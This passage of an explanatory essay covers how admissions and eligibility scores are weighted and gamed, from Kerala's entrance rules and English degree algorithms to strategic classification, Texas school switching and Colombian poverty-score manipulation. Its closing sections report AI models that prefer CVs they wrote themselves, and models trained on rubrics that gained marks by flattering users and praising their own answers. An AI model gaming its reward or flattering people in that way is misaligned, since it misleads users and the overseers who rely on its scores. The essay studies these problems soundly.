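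CBSE students sued, and on 9 July the Kerala High Court (2025) set the change aside and ordered a new list under the original rules. Justice D. K. Singh held that the government could not change the rules after the exam. It also appeared to him that someone had seen how poorly state-board students had done and changed the formula to satisfy them. Onmanorama reported a different explanation from the minister for higher education, who said the old method could have made state-board students lose 35 marks. Two judges dismissed the government's appeal the next day, and Onmanorama quoted their finding that the expert report did not support an entirely different procedure.

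The government then made essentially the same change for 2026. A committee of three officials recommended it in December 2025, and the government published the new rules in the prospectus before anyone applied. CBSE students sued again and lost. The same two Kerala High Court judges who had ruled against the government a year earlier decided the appeal, *Jomon Jaison & Others Versus The State Of Kerala* (2026), on 19 June. They held that courts should leave academic policy to the authorities unless it is unlawful or absurd.

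The court also accepted, correctly, that the new formula never lowers anyone's mark. But when places are limited, an applicant can still lose one because a competitor's mark rises. In the invented example, the old formula put the board A student first. The new formula leaves that student's mark at 84 but raises the board B student's by 1.8 marks, which puts the board B student ahead.

The officials also pointed out that the boards all base their syllabuses on the same national textbooks and that neighbouring Tamil Nadu already used the method. Neither fact shows that the boards mark equally strictly. The officials had charts of how many marks each board's students had gained or lost under the old formula, but a loss could have been a fair correction. The entrance exam offers a better test, since every applicant takes it. The commissioner could group applicants by their adjusted school mark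 under each formula and check whether those from different boards have the same average entrance score. Coaching would complicate the comparison, but there would be more reason to use the formula that brought the averages closer together.

### Comparing schools through the pupils they share

Where there is no common exam, researchers can sometimes build a common scale from pupils who change schools. In South Africa, primary schools award their own final grades, so a 70% from one may represent much more learning than a 70% from another. *Can teachers' grades be compared across schools after all* (Courtney, 2026) describes a method applied to the records of 1.2 million pupils as they moved to secondary school.

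Suppose one pupil leaves primary school A with 58% and another leaves primary school B with 72%. They enter the same secondary school and soon afterwards both get 65% on the same tests. This suggests that A's assessments were 7 points harder than average and B's were 7 points easier. Suppose another pupil from B, also with 72%, goes to a different secondary school and gets 60%. Adjusting for B lowers the 72 to 65, so the remaining 5 points reflect lower marks at the second secondary school. The full model makes all these adjustments at once. Each secondary school takes pupils from 12 primary schools on average, so the links cover at least 98.8% of primary schools in every province.

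Courtney checked the results against the national exam that pupils sit five years later. The adjusted primary grades explained 15% of the variation in maths results, compared with 10% for the original grades. When Courtney ranked the schools on the common scale, 77.1% of them moved to a different fifth of the ranking. Shuffling the schools at random would move 80%, so the original grades were close to useless for ranking schools.

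An admissions office should be more cautious about using the adjusted grades. If a primary school's pupils have tutors at home or learn study habits that their grades don't reflect, they will do better later, and the method will adjust their grades as if the school had assessed them more strictly. National exam results can't rule this out, because the same advantages would raise them too. The adjusted grades may therefore forecast well while also rewarding pupils for having wealthier classmates.

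### Equal weights

Once the components are on comparable scales, the governors still have to justify the weights. Equal weights seem to avoid the problem, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that they often predict well. Dawes standardised each component, set its sign so that higher values predicted a higher outcome, and added the components up. The table shows how strongly different predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

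| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The fitted weights came from regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best match past results. With only about a hundred students, regression picks up chance patterns in the sample that don't recur. The fitted weights did better on the psychiatric data, which covered 861 patients.

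Equal weights also work because components of merit tend to be correlated, so different weights produce similar totals. But small differences in the totals can still change who is admitted. If a college fills 100 places from 300 applicants, and two scoring rules have a correlation of 0.95, typically about 14 of the people admitted under one rule would be rejected under the other, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves. Dawes's results are a good reason not to agonise over weights when the aim is accuracy on average, but the choice of weights can still affect whether an applicant near the cut-off gets in.

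Equal weights are also less neutral than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as one component. If a college gives equal weight to an exam, an essay and a reference, the exam counts for a third. If it lists the exam's two papers separately, the exam counts for half. Kerala's old 1:1:1 rule weighted three school subjects equally, but it would have been just as reasonable for an engineering college to weight them by how much its courses use each one.

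### Weights fitted to an outcome

Governors who agree on a target variable can let past students' results determine the weights. An extra mark in maths then counts for more than an extra mark in chemistry because it has predicted better results, which the governors can check. Kerala could have supported its 5:3:2 ratio with the later marks of its engineering students. Students complained that no proper academic study lay behind the ratio, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC Division Bench dismisses plea challenging KEAM prospectus*.

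The records cover only students the college admitted, which can distort the weights. Those who got in despite weak exam marks usually had something else in their favour, such as an impressive interview. That strength will help them do better than their exam marks suggest, so if the records leave it out, the regression will give the exam too little weight.

Fitted weights can also contradict the purpose of a component. The governors considered adding *k* marks for each mark by which an applicant beat their school's average, which would have helped Rosa. But if past students from high-scoring schools did better at college than others with the same exam mark, the value of *k* that best predicts college results will be negative. At *k* = −0.2, Rosa would lose 4.4 marks and Martin only 2. Governors who wanted to reward progress against the odds would be penalising it, even though the weight fits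 the evidence.

### Asking people for the weights

If a dispute is about values, asking people what they value seems more appropriate than asking a regression. The network that allocates donated organs in the United States has tried this with lungs. From 2005 it used the lung allocation score, which rested on two forecasts for the coming year:

raw score = days of life expected with a transplant − 2 × days expected without one

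A further step converted the raw score to a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose one patient would live 300 days with a transplant and 150 without, and another would live 200 days with one and 80 without. The formula subtracted twice the days without a transplant from the days with one, so the raw scores are 0 and 40, and the second patient, who is closer to death, gets priority. If the formula had multiplied by 1 instead of 2, the first patient would have come first, with a gain of 150 days compared with 120. No medical fact determines whether the number should be 1 or 2.

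In March 2023 the network replaced this score with a composite one. Urgency and survival after transplant each count for 25% of the new score, being a child for 20%, biological traits that make a match harder to find for 15%, the efficiency of getting the lungs to the patient for 10%, and having once donated an organ for 5%. To help set these weights, the network asked patients, doctors and members of the public to compare goals two at a time and say which mattered more, and by how much. It used their answers alongside computer simulations.

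Such questions are hard to answer without knowing the ranges being compared. Urgency may matter more than distance when one person has a week to live and another has a year, but not when they have 50 weeks and 51. Respondents who assume different ranges can give the same answer but mean different things. It is clearer to ask about an exchange, such as how many extra miles of travel are worth accepting to reach someone with a month less to live.

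Respondents also can't easily foresee the effective weights. The 20% for being a child, for example, makes no difference when two adults compete. And after the new score took effect, patients with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors, got fewer transplants than the network had intended, so it raised their points in September 2023. People's stated preferences were a reasonable starting point, but the network still had to check who was getting lungs.

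### Weights chosen for their results

The network changed its points because it disliked a result, and Justice Singh suspected Kerala's government of doing the same. Choosing weights to produce a particular result can be legitimate if the people setting them announce the result they want, can defend it, and change the rule before anyone competes under it. Much of the argument over American admissions is about whether the law allows the intended result.

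In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), which followed from the trial over Harvard's personal ratings, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. A college that still wants a racially mixed class might instead give weight to a permitted variable that carries information about race, such as neighbourhood. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, notes that a college could use the same method to hold down the number of East Asian students by penalising a combination of traits common among them.

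Roland Fryer, Glenn Loury and Tolga Yuret modelled the choice in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (2008). Their college wants the best students it can get while admitting a certain share from group B. If it may consider group membership, it adds a fixed bonus to the score of everyone in group B. If it may not, the best it can do is:

score = expected performance + bonus × probability that someone with these traits is in group B

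Suppose the bonus is 10 points, and group B makes up 80% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 10% of those from another. Everyone from the first neighbourhood gets 8 extra points, including applicants from group A, and everyone from the second gets 1, including applicants from group B. Because so much of the bonus goes to applicants from group A, the college has to raise it to reach its target, which moves the ranking further from expected performance. The weight on neighbourhood then depends little on how well neighbourhood predicts college marks.

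Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak measured this loss in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (2021). Chicago's selective public high schools had replaced racial quotas with places reserved for the highest scorers from each of four tiers of neighbourhood, grouped by social and economic conditions. Ellison and Pathak compared how much this system lowered admitted students' average scores with how much explicit quotas would have lowered them for the same share of minority students. At the two most selective schools, the fall under quotas would have been only 24% and 20% as large.

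The system also admitted fewer low-income students than racial quotas would have, although its tiers were based on disadvantage. This is probably because the top scorers in a poor neighbourhood are often not poor themselves. The efficiency figures assume that the schools' admissions score is the right measure of merit. If the score understates the ability of pupils from poor neighbourhoods, some of the apparent loss of efficiency corrects for that error. The figures also leave out any value people place on a rule that ignores race.

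Fagan thinks there is no clear legal test for substitute variables. The Supreme Court said in 2023 that colleges may not do indirectly what they may not do directly, but it allowed them to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life. Federal appeals courts upheld neutral rules at selective public schools in Virginia a month before that ruling and in Boston about six months after it. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024. In 2025 another appeals court revived a lawsuit over Philadelphia's preference for certain postcodes, finding that the evidence could support a claim of racial purpose. That year the Justice Department also warned institutions receiving federal money against choosing neutral criteria as stand-ins for race. The law was still unsettled going into 2026, and much depended on what a court thought a school was trying to do.

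Fagan proposes examining a model's variables for proxies. Suppose a bank finds that a change of surname and the number of joint accounts predict who will default on a loan. If they stop predicting default once the bank adds marital status to the model, they were only proxies for divorce. Fagan would have courts compare rules that predict equally well and prefer the one whose variables reveal least about the protected trait.

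A bank can sensibly use this test because it can see whether borrowers repay. The test helps less when a college gives weight to poverty to reward applicants for what they have overcome, since no recorded outcome shows whether the weight is accurate. The college could more usefully ask whether it would keep the weight if it had no effect on the racial mix of its students, since governors who believe in rewarding hardship would still keep it.

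### Degree algorithms in England

Some English universities choose the weights after seeing each student's marks. Their degree algorithms, the rules for classifying degrees, calculate each student's average in more than one way and award the best result. Universities UK, which represents the universities, found in 2020 that about 30% of institutions did this and about a third left some marks out of the calculation.

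Suppose a first-class degree requires an average of 70. One calculation weights the second and third years 30:70, and the other weights them 50:50.

| | Second year | Third year | Average at 30:70 | Average at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 75 | 67 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Beth | 65 | 73 | 70.6 | 69.0 |

Each calculation alone would give a first to only one of the two students, but taking the better result gives a first to both. Each set of weights fits a reasonable view of what a degree certifies, but it is harder to justify choosing between those views by which one gives the student a better result.

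Dropping the lowest mark can reverse the order of two students. If one student gets 72, 71, 71, 70, 70 and 58 in six equally weighted modules, their average is 68.7. Without the 58 it is 70.8, which is a first. Another student who gets 69 in every module averages 69 under both rules, so they rank higher when all the marks count but miss a first either way.

The share of students getting firsts rose from 15.8% in 2010–11 to 37.7% in 2020–21, then fell to 28.8% in 2023–24. In *Bachelors’ degree classification algorithms* (2025), the Office for Students, the universities' regulator, objected to dropping low marks and to taking the best of several results. It had investigated three universities and found that all of them did the first and one also did the second. One of its reports describes how the University of West London changed its rules in 2015–16 so that the lowest 20 credits in each of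 two years no longer counted.

The regulator called both practices "inherently inflationary". It asked universities that planned to continue either one after September 2026 to report this by 31 July. It also announced that universities would have to report any algorithm change that their own modelling showed would produce more firsts or upper seconds.

The regulator is right that these rules can only raise a result. But that doesn't show how much of the rise in firsts they caused, or that a plain average best summarises what a student can do. One very bad mark may reflect a bad week. The regulator accepts this, but wants universities to deal with it through their procedures for illness and similar problems. It also thinks dropping only the lowest marks is worse than dropping both the highest and the lowest, which would allow for odd results without favouring higher grades.

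The Office for Students' boundary between acceptable and suspect rules is hard to defend mathematically. *Regulating student awards*, which it published in May 2026, tells universities that they need not report a common kind of borderline rule. Such a rule might award a first for an average of 70, or for an average of 68 with marks of at least 70 in enough modules. Like calculating the average with two different sets of year weightings, this gives students the better of two results. The regulator exempts such borderline rules because they are meant to give a fair outcome across a student's whole set of marks, but a university could say the same of using two sets of weightings.

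Dickinson (2026), in *Superseding a bad mark isn't the same as deleting it*, reports that some universities have responded by widening their borderline zones or giving the final year more weight, which keeps the number of firsts about the same. Dickinson calls this anecdote rather than data. The piece also distinguishes ignoring a bad mark from replacing it after a student retakes the assessment and does better. Replacing the mark has a justification that ignoring it lacks, because the student has produced new evidence. Dickinson estimates that the choice of algorithm alone could move perhaps 15% to 25% of students up a class.

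### Testing a ranking against other weights

An institution can find out which of its decisions depend on debatable weights before it announces them. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission, recommends this kind of sensitivity test for rankings of countries, and it works equally well for applicants:

1. Put the components on a common scale and calculate their effective weights.
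2. Ask each side in the argument for the range of weights it considers reasonable, before anyone sees the results.
3. Recalculate the ranking many times with weights drawn from across those ranges.
4. Repeat this with any other defensible scaling method. Kerala, for example, could run both of its formulas.
5. Record how often each applicant gets a place.

Suppose Nadia, Owen, Priya and Sam are competing for two places, and the governors agree that the exam should count for between 30% and 70%. The marks below are in standard deviations above or below average.

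| | Exam | Essay | Score with exam at 30% | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Nadia | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Sam | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Owen | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Priya gets a place at every weight in the range. Owen never gets one, and weights outside the range wouldn't change that, because Priya and Sam both beat Owen on the exam and the essay. The other place goes to Nadia if the exam counts for less than 52.5% and to Sam if it counts for more. If the governors pick a weight uniformly at random from the range, Nadia gets the place 56% of the time.

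A ranking can pass this test and still be a bad one. If the essay marks reward expensive coaching, they will do so at every weight in the range. If one governor thinks the essay should count for nothing, the governors have to settle that disagreement before agreeing on a range. But the test does show them where a small difference of opinion matters. Here they don't need to argue about Priya or Owen. Unless someone can explain why the exam should count for 55% rather than 50%, the scores give them no good reason to choose between Nadia and Sam. They could read both files again or draw lots.

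## How people change their inputs when the rule is known

Suppose the governors publish a rule and promise to keep it for five years. Next year's applicants will read it before they decide what to study, which school to attend and whether to pay a tutor. Some will improve, for example by learning more maths if the rule gives it more weight. Some will game the rule by raising their scores without becoming better at what the college cares about, perhaps by memorising someone else's essay. Others will leave their marks as they are and move into a category that the rule favours.

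The bonus for beating one's schoolmates gives people a reason to move to a school with a lower average. With *k* at 0.5, Martin and Rosa tied on 95. If Martin transferred to a school like Rosa's, where the average is 62, and still got 90 in the exam, his score would rise to 90 + 0.5 × 28 = 104. He would not have lied or broken any rule, but the governors meant the bonus for people who had made progress from a worse start.

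It is often hard to say where improvement ends and gaming begins. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz's list of seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for the first three, and nobody defends cheating. Whether reallocation, alignment and coaching count as improvement or gaming depends on the details. If a teacher moves lessons from poetry to algebra because the exam covers only algebra, the pupils do learn more algebra, but they learn less poetry.

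### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures that people group under Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Each has a counterpart in admissions:

- Regressional: the highest scores contain more luck than the others. If marks average 60 and ability accounts for 80% of their variation, an applicant with 90 has an expected ability of only 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 84.
- Extremal: the link between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Past students who listed four activities did better than those who listed one, so the college gives a point for each. The top score goes to someone with 20 activities, who is unlike anyone in the records and may have no time to study.
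- Causal: someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, in a way that doesn't bring about the goal. A school notices that pupils who take advanced maths do well at university and enrols everybody. If those pupils did well because they already liked maths, the rest will gain less than the records suggest.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own exploit the measure. An applicant who cares only about getting in pays someone to write the essay.

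Regressional and extremal failures can happen even if no applicant has heard of the rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because ordinary probability theory can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score, and the extremal kind harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Discounting works for estimates, but a college that discounts every mark by the same proportion will get the same ranking as before and still won't know which of its top scorers were lucky.

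*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't resemble what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. Both complaints seem fair. Goodhart described a pattern that tends to collapse under pressure, whereas the regressional kind comes from luck, which affects a measure from its first use. "Adversarial" covers hiring a ghostwriter, changing schools and bribing an official, which a college would have to handle in different ways.

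### Who gains when a component counts for more

A small model shows how the weights affect gaming. Suppose a component has weight *w* in the total score. An applicant can add *m* points to it at a cost of *cm*²/2, so each extra point is harder to get than the last. The number *c* is high for people with little time or money. An extra point adds *w* to the total and costs *cm*, so the applicant stops when the two are equal:

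*m* = *w*/*c*, and the total score rises by *w* × *m* = *w*²/*c*

Let Martin, whose parents can pay for coaching, have *c* = 1, and let Rosa, who works in the evenings, have *c* = 4.

| Weight | Martin's gain | Rosa's gain | Martin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Doubling the weight quadruples Martin's advantage from coaching but only doubles the value of any real difference between him and Rosa. Suppose Rosa is truly one point better on this component and they are level on everything else. With a weight of 1, her lead is worth 1 and Martin's coaching is worth 0.75, so she stays ahead by 0.25. With a weight of 2, her lead is worth 2 but his coaching is worth 3, so he overtakes her. The governors may have raised the weight because they thought the component measured merit well.

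If both had *c* = 1 and the weight were 2, each would gain 4 points at a cost of 2, and their order would stay the same. The effort would still be worthwhile if it added two points of real chemistry knowledge, but probably not if those points came from exam technique.

### Cut-offs and the people who have to clear them

The model treats every extra point as equally valuable. Many institutions use a cut-off instead, which gives people far below it or safely above it no reason to change anything. Computer scientists study this case as strategic classification, a name taken from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). In that paper, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a player called Contestant reads it and may change the facts about themselves, which takes effort or money. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original facts.

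One example is the number of books in an applicant's home, which studies have found to be highly correlated with success at school. If a college used it to select applicants, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. Suppose the college wants applicants whose homes originally had at least 100 books. A place is worth £2,000 to every family, books cost £10 each, and a family will buy them only if the total is less than £2,000. With a cut-off of 100, every family can buy enough books to get in. With a cut-off of 299, a family that started with 100 books will buy 199 more for £1,990, while a family that started with 99 would have to spend £2,000 and won't, so the college admits exactly the applicants it wanted.

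Hardt and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can get as close as one likes to the best possible accuracy if costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has its own price, as owning a given number of books does. In their test on spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. For costs in general, they show that even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is merely better than its near neighbours.

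The higher cut-off protects the college at the families' expense. Someone who already deserved a place may now have to spend £1,990 on books that nobody will read. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one a college would use if nobody reacted also imposes a larger burden.

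They illustrated the point with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cut-off to guard against gaming widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The researchers assumed how hard it is to gain each point, so the data show which group would have to raise its scores more, but not how many borrowers actually try. They advise choosing a cut-off between the one that ignores gaming and the one that gives the institution the most accuracy. They also suggest dropping a component that burdens applicants heavily and improves decisions very little, as a university might do with an admissions test.

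So far every family has paid the same price for books. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, ask what happens when one group can adapt more easily than another. Suppose group A pays £5 per book and group B still pays £10. The table shows how many books a family must start with to get in.

| Cut-off | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 100 |
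| 399 | 0 | 200 |
| 449 | 50 | 250 |
| 499 | 100 | 300 |

The college wants the answer to be 100 in both columns, but no single cut-off can do this. A cut-off of 299 is right for group B but lets in everyone from group A, while 499 is right for group A but shuts out qualified people from group B. Any cut-off in between leads to both kinds of mistake. Hu and colleagues show that this pattern is general in their model when the institution has to apply one rule to everybody, even if it knows each group's costs exactly.

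They found that subsidising the disadvantaged group, as a college might by paying for test preparation, can backfire. Suppose the college had set the cut-off at 299 books to avoid turning away qualified applicants from group B, and now pays half the cost of that group's books. Both groups then pay £5 a book, so the college can raise the cut-off to 499 and classify everyone correctly. But a group B family that started with 200 books used to spend £990 and now spends £1,495. Group A families that started with fewer than 100 books lose their places, and the others pay more. No family is better off, including those that got the subsidy. The harm depends on the college raising its cut-off, so a college that offers free coaching could avoid it by promising to leave the cut-off alone.

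All this work treats effort as wasted. If families read the books, some of what the model counts as a burden would be education.

### Giving less weight to what people can change

A college that takes its weights from past records will tend to give too much weight to inputs that applicants can easily change, because the people in those records had less reason to change their inputs. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far to correct for this. Their model has the same structure as the calculations for Martin and Rosa. Each applicant has a natural mark, which the college wants to know, and a gaming ability, which corresponds to 1/*c*. The observed mark is the natural mark plus the weight times the gaming ability.

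In their main numerical example, natural marks and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. Before anything depends on the mark, it predicts perfectly, so the best-fitting weight is 1. Once the college uses that weight, applicants respond and the mark becomes less informative. The college then collects new data, finds that a lower weight fits better, and adjusts again. It can stop at about 0.68, where the weight it uses is also the one that best fits the resulting data.

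The college can still do better. The table gives the average squared error that follows from their formula, assuming the college subtracts the average effect of gaming. The college would get an error of 1 if it ignored the mark and gave everyone the same estimate.

| How the college chooses | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the mark | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses records from before the mark counted | 1 | 1.00 |
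| Refits until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimises error, allowing for the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 fits the data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. It also reduces gaming, which makes the mark more informative. But the lower weight is hard to keep, because once it is set at 0.59, the college's analysts will find that the new data support a weight of about 0.74, and they will appear to have a good case for raising it.

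In this example, most of the improvement comes from refitting on new data, and lowering the weight below 0.68 removes only another 9% of the error. Frankel and Kartik show that this extra step can matter much more in other cases, such as when the people best at gaming the rule have the weakest natural marks. They also point out that competition discourages it, because a college that deliberately relies less on test scores than its rivals is at a disadvantage in picking students. A group of colleges might therefore all end up at the higher weight unless a government steps in.

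This conclusion depends on the college caring only about the natural mark. If the ability to prepare for a test also helps students at university, the college has reason to reward it, and the advice can reverse.

### Making study the best way to get marks

Kleinberg and Raghavan start from the idea that an institution may welcome some responses to its rule. They ask when a grading rule can make honest work the best way to score well. In their example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. The student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which raises both marks.

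Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Dishonesty is then the quickest way to raise either mark by itself. But if the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, because it raises both marks, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Study remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, more than an hour of study, so the student has a reason to cheat.

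Changing the weights doesn't always help. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, saving 20 minutes. The weights don't affect this saving, so no rule that rewards higher marks could make study worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum can encourage the desired effort whenever there is no quicker way to get the same marks, and that a more complicated formula can't succeed where every weighted sum fails.

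This is a reason for the college to use several components that the same honest work would improve, such as an exam and a supervised essay on the same subject. To choose them, the governors need to know roughly how much each activity raises each mark, and they may not. Applicants may not know either, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who only partly understand the rule or how their efforts affect it.

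### Changing schools in Texas

Evidence on people moving into a favoured category comes from Texas. From 1998 the state guaranteed a place at any of its public universities to everyone who graduated in the top tenth of their high-school class. Courts had stopped the universities from considering race, and legislators hoped that a separate standard for each school would help poor and minority students. The guarantee also gave students a reason to choose a school with weaker classmates.

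Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for position*, compared students' school choices between eighth and tenth grade in the three years before the change and the three years after. They used the scores of each school's first group of students to judge how hard it was to reach the top tenth there, so later changes in the school's intake could not distort the comparison. About a third of the students had a nearby school that would substantially improve their chances of reaching the top tenth. Among those who also seemed likely to apply to Austin or Texas A&M, the two leading universities, an estimated 5.2% switched schools because of the rule.

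The students who switched schools made a sacrifice. At the schools they chose, the level needed to reach the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower and the poverty rate was 22 percentage points higher. Many stayed with their neighbourhood classmates instead of going to a selective "magnet" school. The switches slightly undermined the purpose of the law, because switchers of every race tended to push minority students out of the top tenth at their new schools. The white share of the guaranteed places rose a little as a result, even though Black students with the chance and a reason to switch did so most often, at over 9%.

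These figures come from a statistical model of school choice, not from asking families about their motives. In a separate survey of Texas students, though, 10% of those who had changed high school said they did it to improve their class rank. Cullen and colleagues regard 5% as a minimum, since they could not count families who moved house before eighth grade. The summary of a 2011 draft gave the share as up to 25%. That figure probably reflects another comparison, in which there were about a quarter as many switchers as similar students who would have applied to a leading university and been rejected. The effect was small in absolute terms, at just over 140 students in each year group.

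### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, officials seem to have made most of the changes to the inputs. During the 1990s the government began interviewing poor households and giving each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education, income and family make-up. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Local governments ran the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the exact formula.

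An earlier draft of Camacho and Conover's *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), which covers about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003, describes a sharp drop in the number of families just above 47. The drop appeared in 1998 and grew in later years. The researchers found no such drop when they applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on anyone's benefits.

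Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same town and month whose answers were almost identical. In one town, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews recorded on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, the researchers identified around 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off of 47, compared with about half the population in the 1993 survey, and 91% had been interviewed after 1997. The total depends on how the researchers defined "suspicious", but coincidence would not put nearly all of these people below the cut-off.

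The drop at the cut-off was larger in towns with closely fought elections for mayor, which suggests that politicians were using the score to win votes. Before they had the formula, they exploited the system by holding more interviews around election time, when many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. They already had the motive, but the published formula let officials see which answers to change.

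### Teaching pupils near the pass mark

A cut-off can also lead teachers to concentrate on some pupils at the expense of others. If a government judges a school by the percentage of pupils who score at least 60, raising one pupil's score from 57 to 61 improves the school's result, but raising another's from 30 to 45 does not, even though the second pupil has learned more.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied test scores in Chicago after a new federal law, No Child Left Behind, began in 2002 to hold schools responsible for the share of pupils who passed state tests. They compared ten- and eleven-year-olds who took the tests that year with pupils who had taken them a year earlier and whose scores had been similar two years before the test. Pupils in the middle of the range did better under the new law. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence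 for the strongest was mixed. A 1996 reform in Chicago had produced a similar pattern. Test scores alone can't show what teachers did in class, but a general improvement in teaching would probably have helped the weakest pupils too.

A measure that gives credit for every pupil's progress, as England's Progress 8 does, removes this incentive but does nothing to prevent fraud. Thomas lists Georgia, Indiana, Massachusetts, Nevada, Virginia and Texas among the American states where teachers or principals altered pupils' scores after officials began using those scores to judge them. This can hurt honest teachers, because a pupil who arrives with an inflated score will seem to fall behind. When teachers award the grades themselves, they can be generous without tampering with scores.

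### Applications written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to improve one input, the written application. A carefully tailored cover letter used to take time, so employers could learn something from it about the writer's ability and interest in the job. Economists call this a costly signal. Such a signal works when better candidates can produce it more easily, and in that case people can respond to a rule without making it less accurate. If a language model can write anyone a tailored letter in seconds, good candidates lose that advantage.

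In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com matched the jobs advertised. Before language models arrived, employers would pay considerably more for a worker who had sent a tailored application, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in this market hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the simulation, and employers may find other ways to judge workers, such as paid trials.

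Help with writing can also make an application more informative. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton described an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom received automated help with the writing in their CVs. Employers hired 8% more of those who received help, and the researchers found no sign that these employers were less satisfied. Correcting grammar may let employers see skills an applicant already has, but software that writes the whole application can also hide a lack of skills.

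Employers also use language models to read applications. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that models tend to prefer CVs they have written to those written by people or other models, even when the quality is similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple countermeasures cut the preference by more than half. Without them, an applicant could gain an advantage by finding out which model the employer uses and using it, which is far easier than changing schools.

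### When the optimiser is a machine

A score that leaves out something valuable can do damage even if nobody is trying to cheat. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that divides limited resources among several things people value, but whose score counts only some of them. The machine takes resources from the omitted things whenever doing so raises its score, until those things are as low as they can go. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites this result as formalizing the intuition that leaving out some of our preferences can be catastrophic once the machine uses resources fully. A reader's comment on *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, gives a simple version. Suppose the value of an essay is *x* + *y*, where *x* is evidence and *y* is originality, and limited effort means that *x*² + *y*² can't exceed 2. The best essay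 has *x* = *y* = 1 and a value of 2. A writer scored only on evidence will raise *x* to about 1.41 and let *y* fall to 0, which reduces the value to about 1.41.

AI developers face this problem when they train language models with marking rubrics. For tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice, a second model marks each answer against a written list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues found in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that this worked better on medical questions than having the second model give one overall rating. But Zenan Huang and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) that models could gain marks by complimenting the user and praising their own answers. The researchers added a rubric that penalised both habits. Examiners have long fixed mark schemes in the same way,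 but they can only correct faults that somebody has noticed.

### When a proxy holds up

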